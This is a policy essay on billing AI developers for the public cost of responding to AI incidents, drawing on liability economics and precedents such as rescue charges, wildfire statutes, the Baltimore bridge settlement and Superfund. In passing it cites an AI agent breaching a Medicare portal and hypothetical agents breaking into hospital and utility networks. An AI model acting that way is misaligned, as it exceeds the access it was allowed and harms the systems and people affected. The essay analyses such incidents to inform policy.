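For a solvent developer, the charge affects only decisions about safety measures that cost between $20 million and $23 million. The developer would buy cheaper measures without the charge, and more expensive ones would not be worth buying even with it. The charge has a much larger effect when the response makes up most of an incident's cost, as it often does with hoaxes and with intrusions that officials catch before anyone is harmed. If an incident costs $3 million to respond to and does $500,000 of other harm,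 a developer that does not pay for the response bears only a seventh of the total cost.

Whether the charge changes the developer's behaviour also depends on how well the rest of the law works. If courts made the developer pay for only half of the other losses, the measure would save it $10 million if the public response were free and $13 million if it were charged the full cost of that response. The measure costs $22 million, so the developer would not pay for it in either case.

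Instead of strict liability, courts often apply a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than it should have. A developer that bought the measure would then owe nothing even if the incident happened. Without the measure, it would face a 2% chance of paying for everything, an expected bill of $46 million, so it would spend the $22 million on the measure. It would still do so if the response were free to the developer, because its expected bill without the measure would be $40 million.

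That holds only if the court thinks the developer should have bought the measure. A court that counted the victims' losses but not the cost of the public response would value the measure at $20 million and conclude that a careful developer did not need to buy it. Response costs therefore matter under a negligence rule even if the government never bills the developer for them.

### Developers that cannot pay

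*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a party facing a debt larger than its assets will treat the debt as equal to those assets. Someone with $30,000 will take no more care to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. In the hypothetical case, a strictly liable developer needs at least $2,200 million at stake before the measure pays for itself, because the measure reduces its expected liability by 1% of that sum, or $22 million. Under a negligence rule, $1,100 million is enough, because buying the measure removes the entire 2% risk of liability. Shavell likewise finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. But the developer in the example has only $1,000 million, so it would not buy the measure under either rule.

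A small effect works in the other direction. If a developer is going to lose everything in an incident anyway, its creditors cannot take the money it has already spent on safety. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this makes care cheaper but matters little for rare disasters. Here the effect is worth 1% of $22 million, or $220,000.

A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for a 2% chance of owing $2,300 million would cost $46 million a year at a fair price. Of this, $26 million would cover liability that the developer would never have to pay because it exceeds the developer's assets. A legal requirement to insure can restore the incentive to take care, provided insurers can observe how careful a developer is and set its premium accordingly.

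Governments can also extend liability to a parent company, or to anyone else who has money and some control over the developer. They can require a minimum level of assets, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that ought to be in business. For example, a firm with $1,000 million could easily afford the incident's expected cost of $46 million a year, but could not pay for the incident itself. A regulator could also order the developer to adopt the measure. This works whatever the developer owns, but the regulator has to know which measures are worthwhile, and the developer still avoids paying much of the cost of incidents that happen anyway.

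To assess how many AI companies are judgment-proof, Trout, who works for an AI insurer, looked at which of them could have paid an unexpected $20 billion in mid-2025, almost nine times the total in the hypothetical case. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could have. Smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it if investors had given them more money.

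The finances of the younger companies can change quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected $13 billion for 2025. But creditors can't necessarily collect from that revenue, and one report put OpenAI's 2024 loss at $5 billion. Trout expects the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

Many deployers are in a weaker financial position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof case, because young companies with limited funds often provide them. These companies also tend to limit their liability in their terms of service. Those terms would not normally bind a public agency that never agreed to them, but even with a good claim, the agency could recover very little from a company with no money.

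Trout thinks economists have focused too much on this problem. The usual model assumes that a company cares only about its current assets, but its owners also stand to lose future profits. Suppose bankruptcy would cost the hypothetical developer's owners $1,500 million in future profits on top of their $1,000 million of assets. The measure would then save them $25 million, and they would buy it. But charging for the response would still make no difference, because the other $2,000 million of claims would bankrupt the company anyway.

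### Delaying the call for help

A developer that expects a bill for an emergency response may put off asking for one. It may try to fix the problem quietly, or hope that nobody notices. During the delay, an intruder may spread to other networks, making the eventual response more expensive and less effective. Mountain rescuers similarly worry that climbers who expect a charge will delay calling for help.

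Billing developers for emergency response may discourage them from reporting incidents, mainly those that only they know about. A hospital whose systems have failed will not delay calling for help because the developer might later be billed. But it may hesitate if it expects to pay for the help itself, which the US cyber fund's rules allow. This is a good reason to charge whoever caused the incident rather than whoever called for help.

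*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that authorities can get people to report harm they have caused by charging them no more than they would expect to pay, on average, if they stayed silent.

Suppose the response to a breach costs $20 million, and the authorities discover one in four unreported breaches. If they bill the full $20 million whether the developer reports the breach or is caught, reporting costs the developer $20 million, while silence costs it $5 million on average. A developer that cares only about money will stay silent. To make reporting less expensive than silence, the government could cut the bill for reported breaches to just under $5 million, or keep it at $20 million and charge a little over $80 million for unreported breaches that it discovers.

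Cutting the bill weakens deterrence only slightly. The developer already expected to pay only $5 million per breach, so a certain charge of about the same size gives it almost the same reason to prevent one. The authorities also save the expense of finding out who was responsible, and a developer that dislikes risk benefits from knowing what it will owe. But taxpayers pay three-quarters of the response cost. Raising the penalty for silence is better in principle, because the developer then pays the full $20 million, as the standard model requires.

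Either method becomes harder to use as the chance of discovery falls. With AI incidents the chance may be very low, since much of the evidence is in the developer's own records. If the authorities would discover only 2% of unreported breaches, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $1 billion before a company would do better to report a breach and pay a $20 million bill. Many companies could not pay that penalty, so the threat would not deter them. If a regulator could inspect developers' logs, and this raised the chance of discovery to 25%, the penalty would only have to exceed $80 million.

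The need for cleanup strengthens the case for getting firms to report. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) finds that firms that report always clean up efficiently, while silent firms clean up only if an enforcement authority catches them. The government can also threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no cost, so it can achieve the same deterrence while spending less on enforcement. In an AI emergency, early notice can be worth more than the bill, because responders can cut off an agent's access or replace stolen passwords before anyone uses them.

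One way to apply these ideas is to charge developers more the longer they wait to report an incident. For example, a developer could pay a quarter of the response cost if it gave notice within 24 hours, half if it gave notice within a week, and the full cost plus a penalty after that. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that criminals who confess before the police have much evidence should get a larger reduction in punishment than those who confess when the police are about to arrest them.

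The government would have to decide when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when the developer discovers the incident, a company can keep its discount by monitoring poorly. Discovery can also be slow. OpenAI took almost two months to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. It would be better to start the 24 hours when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Officials would have to argue about when that was, but developers would have a reason to monitor their systems.

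Even a well-designed discount will not persuade everyone. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people underestimate the chance or size of the penalty for silence, and others do not know they have done anything wrong. They also think the discounts governments offer are often too small.

A discount can also be too generous. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research on offences such as securities fraud and foreign bribery. Lighter punishment for companies that report themselves makes crime less likely up to some point, but more likely beyond it. A developer that could cancel any response bill by promptly emailing a report would have no reason to count that bill when deciding whether to buy the $22 million measure.

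### When the agency spends someone else's money

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the firm that pays for the cleanup has an incentive to choose the right amount of it. In an AI emergency, however, a public agency makes that choice and bills the developer.

Officials who care about the victims but not about the developer's money would spend $400 million instead of $300 million in the hypothetical case. The extra $100 million would prevent $50 million of losses and cost their own budget nothing, but it would leave society $50 million worse off. An agency might also be tempted to add equipment it had wanted for years.

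An agency that has to pay for everything itself may instead spend too little, because other people bear much of the harm. If it runs out of money at $200 million, the total cost is $2,400 million instead of $2,300 million. Cost recovery can therefore improve a response as well as inflate it.

The developer needs protection from inflated bills, and a test of reasonable cost is the obvious way to provide it. The developer repays what a sensible agency, knowing what responders knew at the time, would have spent of its own money. Judging the spending in hindsight would be unfair to responders, particularly after false alarms. Moving patients out of a hospital may be the right decision even if the threat turns out not to be real, and officials who feared they would not be reimbursed might wait too long.

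The payment rule also has to specify who must prove whether a cost was reasonable. If the agency must justify each item, its staff may spend time collecting receipts when they should be responding to the emergency. Putting the burden of proof on the developer lets staff focus on the response, but the developer will need access to the agency's records to challenge any cost.

Making the agency bear a small share of the cost would not replace this test. If the agency could recover 90% of its spending, the last $100 million would cost it $10 million and prevent $50 million of losses, so it would still spend the money. It would stop at the right point only if its share were more than half, and a share that large might make it reluctant to start.

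An agency that keeps whatever it collects has a reason to favour incidents where it can bill a rich company over an anonymous attack on a small town's water supply. If all the money goes to the treasury, staff have little reason to record the hours needed for a bill. A sensible compromise is to let the agency keep only enough to cover its documented extra costs.

### Charity hazard

Free help can also make potential victims less careful. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care or buy less insurance because they expect the government to step in. A water utility that expects free technicians and new hardware after an attack has less reason to keep backups or buy cyber insurance. The same would be true even if the developer eventually paid the bill, because the utility would still get the help for free.

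Much of the evidence comes from floods. European governments gave citizens billions of euros after the 2002 floods, and in *Charity Hazard*, Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007) asked why so much of the damage was uninsured. One explanation is that people don't buy insurance because they expect aid. In the United States, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky found that a $1 increase in average aid grants reduced average insurance coverage by about $6.

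That effect is smaller than it sounds, because the $6 is a reduction in the most a policy would pay, not in what a household would expect to receive. The grants did not change how many people bought insurance, and government loans had no effect at all. *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Flood Insurance* (Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues, 2013) compared Austria, which assures people of partial relief, with Germany, where politicians decide on full relief after each disaster. It found that the design of a relief scheme also affects how far it displaces private insurance in these countries.

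Keeping relief modest does not remove the problem entirely. In *Incentives and Government Relief for Risk*, Kaplow uses a theoretical model to show that government relief is inefficient even when it is smaller than the insurance people would otherwise have bought.

The flood research suggests treating containment and rebuilding differently, though hospitals and utilities may not behave like homeowners. Free containment does relatively little to encourage carelessness, because a hospital still suffers the disruption. Stopping an attack there also protects everyone else on the network, while new hardware mainly benefits the hospital that receives it. A government could therefore provide the emergency team for free and lend the money for the hardware.

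Developers can rely on the government too. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster or to let a critical industry collapse, and a developer that knows this has less to fear from an incident. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), suggests that governments could reduce this moral hazard by making their role as insurer of last resort explicit, although existing programmes price risk too crudely to do this well. Recovering response costs from the developer is simpler and addresses part of the problem, because the developer still expects to pay for the response.

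### How much AI gets built

The payment rule affects which products a developer releases as well as how carefully it runs them. Suppose a product would earn its developer $42 million a year before any spending on safety or incidents. The safety measure costs $22 million, and the incident that might still happen has an expected cost of $23 million, so the total expected cost to society is $45 million. That is more than the product earns, so it is not worth running, and a developer that had to pay the full cost would drop it.

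If the response were free, the developer would skip the measure, expect to pay 2% of $2,000 million, or $40 million, and run the product for an expected profit of $2 million. A developer with only $1,000 million of assets would expect to lose $20 million and keep $22 million. Under a negligence rule, a solvent developer would buy the measure, owe nothing more and keep $20 million, while other people bore the remaining $23 million of expected cost. Polinsky and Shavell found the same weakness in the negligence approach to pollution, where consumers buy too much of the polluting product.

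The example so far leaves out benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A model may help researchers who never pay for it, or give rivals ideas for improving their own products. If the product brought other people $10 million of benefits a year, its total benefits would be $52 million, and society would gain because its costs are only $45 million. But a developer that received only $42 million and had to pay all the costs would still drop it. On this view, developers should not have to pay all of AI's costs if they cannot capture all of its benefits.

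*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites research finding that traditional liability rules often discourage useful developments. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance handles unexpected AI losses more efficiently than liability without fault, and says it already works for car accidents and medical expenses. Such insurance can compensate people who are hurt, but it gives the developer no reason to prevent the harm and would rarely cover police overtime or a national response team.

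Free emergency response is a poor way to reward developers for benefits to others, because it is worth most to those whose products cause the most emergencies. In the example, it is worth $6 million a year to the developer without the safety measure and $3 million with it. The developer of a product that did just as much good and never caused an incident would get nothing. A research grant or tax credit of $10 million would reward the benefits directly. The developer in the example would then run the product, buy the safety measure and make $7 million, even if it were charged in full for the response.

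Developers also avoid some of the costs they cause, such as small checks that nobody bills for, so a developer that pays every claim against it may still pay less than the full cost.

The objection is stronger when no grant is available. A government that charged in full for emergency response and paid nothing for wider benefits would stop some worthwhile products. Developers of open-weight models would have a particularly good case for support, because they give away much of the value of their work. They would also have a good case for receiving that support as a grant, which they could keep whether or not an incident required an emergency response.

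## Charging for rescue and emergency services

A developer that can pay will take more care if it expects to be billed for the emergency response. In the United States, though, a city or state often has no right to charge for it. Under judge-made common law, a government cannot recover the cost of ordinary emergency services from whoever made them necessary unless a statute allows it. Lawyers call this the free public services doctrine, and the Wyoming Supreme Court (2015) described it as the general rule that other jurisdictions had adopted.

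### The Flagstaff derailment

On 31 March 1981, four railway tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department ordered an evacuation, in some places up to a mile from the train, in case the gas leaked or exploded. The city spent $41,954.81 on overtime, emergency equipment, medical staff and food for evacuees. It sued the railway for the money, arguing that the company had been negligent or had carried on an unusually dangerous activity.

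In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983), which scholars still quote, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the city could not recover the cost of its emergency response from the railroad. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that companies and their insurers did not expect to pay for public services, and that a new rule would upset their plans. Taxes already spread the cost across the city's residents, which he thought "neither irrational nor unfair". Private victims can sue because, unlike the city, they have no way to spread their losses like this. He also thought legislatures should decide the question because it concerned public spending. Arizona's cities would notice the expense and could ask for a new law if they disliked paying it.

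The result would have been the same whether the railway was careless or strictly liable, because a government was claiming the cost of a normal public service. The court was only predicting how Arizona's state judges would rule, and they were free to disagree.

Kennedy listed several exceptions. A government can recover its costs if a statute or regulation says so, or if a federal law would not work otherwise. It can sometimes recover the cost of ending a public nuisance, such as toxic waste in drinking water. It can also claim the cost of protecting its own property, as the federal government did after fighting a fire that threatened a national forest.

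The property exception may not cover much of the cost of responding to an AI incident. In a 1984 case that Guttel and Porat (2020) cite in *Tort Liability and the Risk of Discriminatory Government*, New York's highest court let New York City claim against an electricity company for damage to city property, but not for wages and overtime. Staff time is likely to be the largest cost when a government investigates a breach.

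### Arguments over the rule

Luschei (1986), in *Government Recovery of Emergency Service Expenditures*, objected that the railway could have acted to prevent the derailment, while the city could only respond. If companies had come to expect free help, that might have made them careless. A legislature's silence also doesn't show that it wants taxpayers to pay, because its members may never have considered the question or may have left it to the courts. Luschei also noted that the Supreme Court case Kennedy relied on was about Congress's control of federal money, which had little to do with a city suing under state law.

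A Michigan court had taken a different approach in 1977. Officials in Brandon Township feared that a privately owned dam would burst and repeatedly warned its owners. The owners did nothing, so the township repaired the dam and sued for $15,431.96, the part of the cost that the state had not covered. The appeals court allowed the claim to go ahead because the township had performed the owners' duty. Luschei thought the same reasoning would have applied to Flagstaff's case. The comparison is a little strained, because a dam's owner clearly has a duty to maintain it, while a railway's duty to feed evacuees is less clear.

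Lytton (2002), in *Should Government Be Allowed to Recover the Costs of Public Services*, called for courts to abolish the doctrine, partly on the grounds that it is unfair and inefficient. Krauss (2007) replied in *Public Services Meet Private Law* that the doctrine follows from the basic requirements of a negligence claim. A claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty, and nobody owes the government a duty not to need its services. Krauss also warned that abolition could lead governments to bill careless smokers who start fires, or to charge for the special schooling of children with preventable medical problems. In his view, the doctrine's critics avoided this difficulty only by confining their demands to corporations.

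Krauss has the better argument about what judges should do without a statute. A court that made one company pay for an evacuation would find it hard to explain why the next defendant should not pay for a school. A legislature can avoid this problem by specifying which costs can be recovered and who must pay them, and Luschei's point about prevention is a good reason to pass such a statute.

Legislatures and city councils have written many exceptions to the free public services doctrine, which generally bars governments from suing to recover the cost of emergency services. Guttel and Porat report that by 2010, local governments in at least 26 states were charging people for police and fire services after accidents. The charges were unpopular, and twelve states limited them between 2008 and 2011. Courts have also widened the exceptions, for example by letting a city sue over conduct that keeps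 recurring. But the doctrine still defeats some claims, such as Erie County, New York's suit for the cost of responding to a disaster, according to Aisen (2013) in *Examining the "Free" in Free Public Services Doctrine*.

### Ambulances

American ambulance services commonly bill patients simply for needing help. Luschei contrasts this with the police, who do not charge a homeowner for investigating strange noises in the backyard. An ambulance bill is usually a flat charge for the call plus a charge per mile. No single national limit applies, and how much of the bill a service collects depends largely on whether the patient has insurance.

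The equivalent for AI would be to bill a hospital for the emergency response after an agent disabled its computers. The bill would discourage the hospital from calling for help and give the developer no reason to be more careful.

### Negligent hikers in New Hampshire

New Hampshire charges hikers and others for rescue only if they needed it because of their own negligence. Its Fish and Game Department, which runs searches and rescues, has been able to bill them since 2008. *Search and Rescue Response Expenses; Recovery*, a law published by the New Hampshire General Court (the state legislature), makes them liable for the "reasonable cost" of the response and sets no maximum. Payment is normally due within 30 days. If they don't pay, the department can sue for the money with interest and legal fees, and can ask the state to suspend their driving licences.

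New Hampshire's Fish and Game Department decides which hikers were negligent, but a hiker can contest the bill in court. Edward Bacon, a Michigan man with an artificial hip that had dislocated five times, hiked the state's Franconia Ridge when high winds and heavy rain were forecast. He tried to jump over a rock ledge and had to be rescued. The state's Supreme Court held him liable for the cost, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice. In August 2026, Fish and Game said it would bill four hikers rescued from the same ridge because it considered them unprepared, Tuohy (2026) reports in *NH Fish and Game to bill hikers for rescue from Franconia Ridge*.

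Colonel Kevin Jordan, the department's head of law enforcement, said it billed 10 to 12 people a year out of about 180 missions (Patkin, 2023, *NH Hike Safe cards protect hikers from costly rescues. Who's buying them?*). It sends no bill if the hiker died.

The charges also bring in little money. New Hampshire Fish and Game's *Search and Rescue Funding* gives older figures of about two dozen billable rescues a year and a 61% collection rate. If those rescues cost $1,635 each, the average for a mission, the department would have collected about $24,000 a year, compared with average spending of about $309,000. It may have collected more, because one long search can cost as much as $150,000. Even so, the department concluded that the law had done little to close its funding gap.

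The state has raised much more from the Hike Safe card, which it introduced in 2015. A card costs $25 a year for one person or $35 for a family, and exempts the holder from paying for a rescue that resulted from negligence. Hunting and fishing licences and boat and snowmobile registrations give the same protection. The protection does not cover people who cause an emergency recklessly or on purpose. In 2023 the state sold 14,282 cards and raised $364,775, according to the City of Rochester's *Hike Smart and Responsibly and Get Your Hike Safe Card*. That was more than the department had spent on rescues in an average year of the previous decade.

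Only 18 of the 121 hikers the department helped in 2023 had a card. Without knowing how many of the state's hikers carry one, we can't tell whether cardholders are more careful. Jordan told the Concord Monitor that most buyers are responsible people and that the department had never billed a cardholder. Many buyers seem to be donating as much as buying protection.

A similar card would be a mistake for AI developers. Hikers who no longer fear a bill still want to avoid getting hurt, but a developer that had paid in advance to avoid being billed for negligence would have much less reason to be careful, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Small payments from many companies could still raise useful money, provided they did not exempt a careless company from being billed.

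Jordan himself has argued that general taxes should pay for rescues. "We're doing work that a taxpayer would be expected to pay for," he said, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *New Hampshire search and rescue missions are getting more expensive* (2022).

### Drunk drivers and false alarms

In California, drivers who negligently cause an incident while under the influence of alcohol or drugs must pay public agencies for their emergency response, up to $12,000 per incident. Local agencies send the bills, and there seems to be no statewide total of what they collect.

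This charge is easy to apply because the driver is usually at the scene and a test shows whether he or she was drunk. No similar test shows whether an AI developer was careless. A regulator could bring agencies closer to one by setting clear safety rules, such as a requirement to keep untested agents off the open internet. An agency could then charge a developer for breaking a rule, without arguing about what a reasonable developer would have done.

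Many American cities charge for repeated false alarms. The owner of a burglar alarm typically gets a few free police visits each year and then pays a fee for each further one, often on a rising scale. The fee is meant to cover some or all of the cost of sending officers, and each city sets its own limits. A successful scheme may collect little, because owners repair their alarms or stop using them.

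This approach would suit AI products that cause many small emergencies. A city could allow a robotaxi company a few stalled cars a year and charge a fixed fee for each one after that. The city would only have to count the calls, without proving negligence or calculating an officer's hourly cost each time. The same approach could work for home assistants or security cameras that call the police automatically.

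Fees for repeat incidents would not help with a single large hoax. Even the common law may allow a claim in that case, since Krauss, who otherwise defends free public services, accepts that a prank call to the fire department is arguably fraudulent. Someone who deliberately used an AI-generated picture to send out rescuers might therefore be liable without a new statute, though the city would still have to find that person.

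### California's wildfire bills

California also charges anyone who negligently starts a wildfire, or lets a fire escape, for the cost of fighting it and of any rescue or emergency medical services. The statute sets no fixed limit on these costs. Under a 1984 addition, the state can also claim the cost of investigating the fire, plus accounting and collection costs, which were originally limited to 10% of the main bill.

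Luschei describes how a court reviewed one of these bills in 1976. The state had to show that it spent the money fighting the fire, that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the expense, and that the expense was reasonable. The defendant, the electricity company Southern California Edison, had to pay $21,548.19. The state had calculated this sum from activity cards that fire crews kept on their vehicles, purchase orders, and other records of what the crews had used.

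How much the state can collect for a large fire depends heavily on who started it. A camper may owe millions of dollars and have almost none of it, while a power company can often pay. The same would be true of AI incidents, where the responsible party might be a teenager with an open-weight model or one of the largest companies in the world.

Wildfire charges are the best model here for a serious AI incident, because the bill goes to whoever caused the emergency, no matter who called for help. The activity cards are also worth copying. If an agency opened a separate account for each incident on the first day and staff recorded their hours against it, the agency could avoid much of the later argument about salaries. Records like these would have made it easier for Australia to calculate the cost of its response to the Medicare breach.

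The statute should list investigation costs separately. Putting out a fire usually costs more than finding out how it started, but in an incident involving an AI agent, the investigation may account for most of the cost. A law that covered only "emergency services" could exclude the cost of months spent analyzing a developer's logs.

### The Baltimore bridge settlement

Early on 26 March 2024, the cargo ship *Dali* lost power while leaving the port of Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the shipping channel. More than 1,500 responders and 500 specialists worked on the response, which included removing 50,000 tons of debris to reopen the channel, according to Claims Journal's *Cargo-Ship Owner to Pay US $102M Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse, DOJ Says* (2024).

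The federal government sued the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, for $103,078,056 under the Oil Pollution Act, general maritime law and the Rivers and Harbors Act, which protects shipping channels. In October 2024 the companies agreed to pay $101,980,000, almost 99% of the claim. The money was to go to the Treasury and to the agencies that had done the work, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement for Over $100M in Civil Lawsuit*.

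The government had advantages that it would often lack after an AI incident. Everyone knew which ship had hit the bridge, the companies could pay, and the laws were already in place. The government recovered its money seven months after the collapse and avoided what could have been years of litigation.

The federal claim could still have become nearly worthless, because the companies had gone to court to cap what they owed at $44 million under a law from 1851 (Fortune, 2024). Other claims were far larger, including Maryland's, which later settled separately for $2.25 billion, although the companies could get some of that back (WCBM, *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement*, 2026). If the federal government and Maryland had shared $44 million in proportion to these sums, the federal government would have received about $2 million. A legislature that limits developers'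 liability for AI incidents should therefore say whether the limit covers the cost of the public response.

Local governments had more trouble. Baltimore County asked the companies for its search-and-rescue expenses and its economic losses, according to Law360's *Baltimore County Defends Bid For Bridge Economic Losses*. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the city's and the county's claims for economic damage, as Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*. Neither government owned the bridge, and under a 1927 Supreme Court decision they could claim economic losses only if their own property was damaged. The judge let the city continue with a claim over a water main under the river and gave the county a chance to prove an interest in damaged waterways and shorelines. It is less clear what happened to the claim for rescue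 expenses.

After an AI incident, governments could have similarly unequal rights to recover their costs. If Congress gave a statutory right only to federal agencies, a county that had spent a week delivering water would still have to rely on the common law. Any such statute should explicitly cover state and local responders.

### Do charges make people call too late?

Rescue organisations often object that people who fear a bill will wait too long before asking for help. A hiker with a twisted ankle may try to limp down, and rescuers then have to search for him at night. In New Hampshire, a two-hour search costs $500 or $600, and a helicopter can add $80,000. If the state really collects about $24,000 a year from negligent hikers, a single delayed call that made a helicopter necessary would cost more than three years of that income.

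There is little evidence that fear of a bill makes people delay calling for help. New Hampshire publishes its number of rescue missions, their cost and its collection rate, but these figures don't show how long people waited before calling. They also exclude hikers who feared a bill and got down safely without calling. A better study would compare the time between accidents and calls for help before and after 2008, both in New Hampshire and in neighbouring states that don't charge. Even then, improvements in mobile phone coverage over the period would make the results hard to interpret.

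The evidence that charges make hikers more careful is no better. Jordan told Patkin that people "prepare a little better" than they did before the state began billing. He has long experience, but he also runs the programme, and he credits the improvement partly to the state's safety education.

Judges have considered a similar worry in cases about injured firefighters. Some lawyers argued that property owners might hesitate to report a fire if they had to compensate firefighters who were hurt. Guttel and Porat note that the legal scholar William Prosser called this argument "preposterous", and courts have tended to agree. People still have reason to report a fire, because they want to save themselves and their property and to limit what they will owe to others.

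People whose house is on fire will probably call for help even if they could be charged for it. A hiker with a twisted ankle is more likely to delay, because the danger grows slowly and he may think he can manage. A patient with chest pain may also put off calling an ambulance, hoping that it is only indigestion. The risk of delay is probably greatest when people are unsure whether they need help and know that it could be expensive.

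New Hampshire's law reduces the risk that people will delay calling for help, at least in theory, because most people who call owe nothing. But a frightened hiker may have heard only that the state charges for rescues, and is unlikely to look up the definition of negligence. A company's lawyers can check the definition and estimate the bill before anyone contacts the authorities. AI developers are therefore less likely than hikers to delay because they misunderstand the rules, and more likely to delay because they have calculated what they would owe.

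A developer also has less to fear from waiting than a hiker does. If its agent has broken into a government server, someone else suffers the damage, and there may be a good chance that nobody will notice. Prosser's argument doesn't apply to such a developer unless it expects to pay for the damage a delay would cause.

A legal duty to report only partly solves the problem. California's 24-hour deadline covers only the most dangerous incidents, so lawyers can argue that a breach falls outside it. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach even though nobody had threatened to bill it, which suggests that companies have other reasons to wait. A response charge might add only a little to those reasons.

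The charge would matter more for a small intrusion, where the response may make up most of the cost. Even then, a discount for early notice is better than a free response.

### What a charge would bring in after an AI incident

In the hypothetical case of the hospitals and water utilities, the government would recover none of its $300 million without a statute, except the cost of any repairs to public systems that fall within the property exception.

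Suppose a statute modelled on California's wildfire law allowed it to bill the developer for the full amount. Its claim would compete with $2,000 million of other claims for the developer's $1,000 million. The result depends on where the statute places the government among the creditors:

| Rule | Government recovers ($ million) | Others recover ($ million) | Others receive per dollar claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
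| No statute | 0 | 1,000 | 50 cents |
| Statute, all claims rank equally | 130 | 870 | 43 cents |
| Statute, government ranks first | 300 | 700 | 35 cents |

Dagan and White drew attention to this competition between governments and victims in *Governments, Citizens, and Injurious Industries* (2000), when American states were suing whole industries for public costs. Taxpayers can absorb a loss of $130 million more easily than a patient can absorb a cut in compensation for an injury, so there is a good case for paying injured people first. But if the government had to wait until all other claimants had been paid, it would again recover nothing. A response charge is much more useful after a smaller incident, when the developer can pay everyone.

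Guttel and Porat doubt that simple repayment is the right charge even then. Rescuers who are busy with one careless person cannot help others, and the bill leaves out the resulting harm. A bill to Waymo for police time during the San Francisco blackout would have left out this kind of harm too. They also worry that agencies which recover their costs will give better service to people who can pay. A fire department might station more engines in a rich neighbourhood, for instance. Billing the developer instead of the hospital avoids much of this problem, since the agency can recover as much for an emergency at a poor hospital as for one at a rich hospital.

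They propose instead basing the charge on the precaution the careless person failed to take. Suppose a hiker could have avoided getting lost by carrying equipment that costs $50, and that hikers without it have a 1% chance of needing rescue. A charge of $50 divided by 1%, or $5,000, is just enough to make buying the equipment worthwhile. It is also much easier to pay than the $100,000 a helicopter rescue might cost.

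The same formula does not work for the hypothetical developer, which failed to buy a $22 million safety measure and had a 2% chance of an incident. The charge would be $1,100 million, more than the developer has. For cases like this, Guttel and Porat suggest that the government charge for the missing precaution whether or not anything goes wrong. A park could charge hikers without the right equipment a higher entrance fee. A regulator could charge the developer slightly more than $22 million for each year it operated without the measure. If inspectors would catch only 80% of such developers, the charge would need to be a little over $27.5 million.

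A company with $1 billion could afford that, and would be better off buying the measure. The regulator would have to know which measures were worth buying and inspect developers that had never had an incident, which could be expensive. Taxpayers would also have to pay for the emergencies that still happened, unless the government set aside the money from the charge to cover them.

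## Superfund: respond first, then recover the cost from those responsible

Despite the free public services doctrine, a government can bill for its response if a statute allows it. The most ambitious American statute of this kind is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund), which deals with toxic waste. Congress passed it in 1980, after badly contaminated land was discovered in the late 1970s at places such as Love Canal in New York, where companies had dumped chemicals, sometimes decades earlier. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site first and bill the companies connected with it afterwards. If those companies no longer exist or can't pay, a trust fund can cover the cost.

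### From the first alarm to the bill

EPA can respond when a hazardous substance escapes into the environment or there is a substantial threat that it will. The law generally excludes petroleum, and a separate fund covers oil spills. A company connected with the site is liable once an actual or threatened release causes someone to spend money on a response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA)* (2021). Because a threat is enough, a company may have to pay for the response to a leak that never happened. An AI statute would need a similar provision to cover false alarms and precautionary shutdowns.

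EPA's policy is to negotiate first, but it can order a company to do the work if the danger is imminent and substantial. A company that refuses without good reason can owe what the government spends as a result, plus punitive damages of up to three times that amount. If the government spends $10 million, the company could owe $40 million. A company that obeys can ask the trust fund to repay it, but must prove that it was not liable or that the order was arbitrary. A solvent company therefore has a strong reason to start work immediately and dispute the order afterward.

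Orders could save even more money in an AI emergency, because often only the company hosting a model can shut it down. A developer might stop an agent in minutes at almost no cost, while public agencies could spend weeks trying to keep it out of one network after another.

CERCLA also addresses the risk that an agency will overspend. The government can recover its costs if they are "not inconsistent" with the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal rules for responding to spills. Courts have generally read this to mean that the company being charged must prove a cost was improper. A private company that cleans up a site and sues others for the money must show that its own costs were necessary and consistent with the plan. An AI version would need its own response plan, which an agency such as CISA would have to write before an emergency. Developers could then comment on the rules, and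 responders would know which costs they could recover.

### Who has to pay

CERCLA makes four classes of people and companies liable:

- the current owner or operator of the site
- anyone who owned or operated it when the dumping took place
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of the waste, which usually means the company that produced it
- anyone who transported the waste and chose the site.

Responsible parties are strictly liable, so a company that followed the best practice of its day still has to pay. Liability is also retroactive, covering waste that companies dumped before 1980. It is normally joint and several, so EPA can collect the whole cost from any one of the responsible parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains that liability is this broad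 to leave as little of the cost as possible to general taxpayers, because they had no involvement in the pollution.

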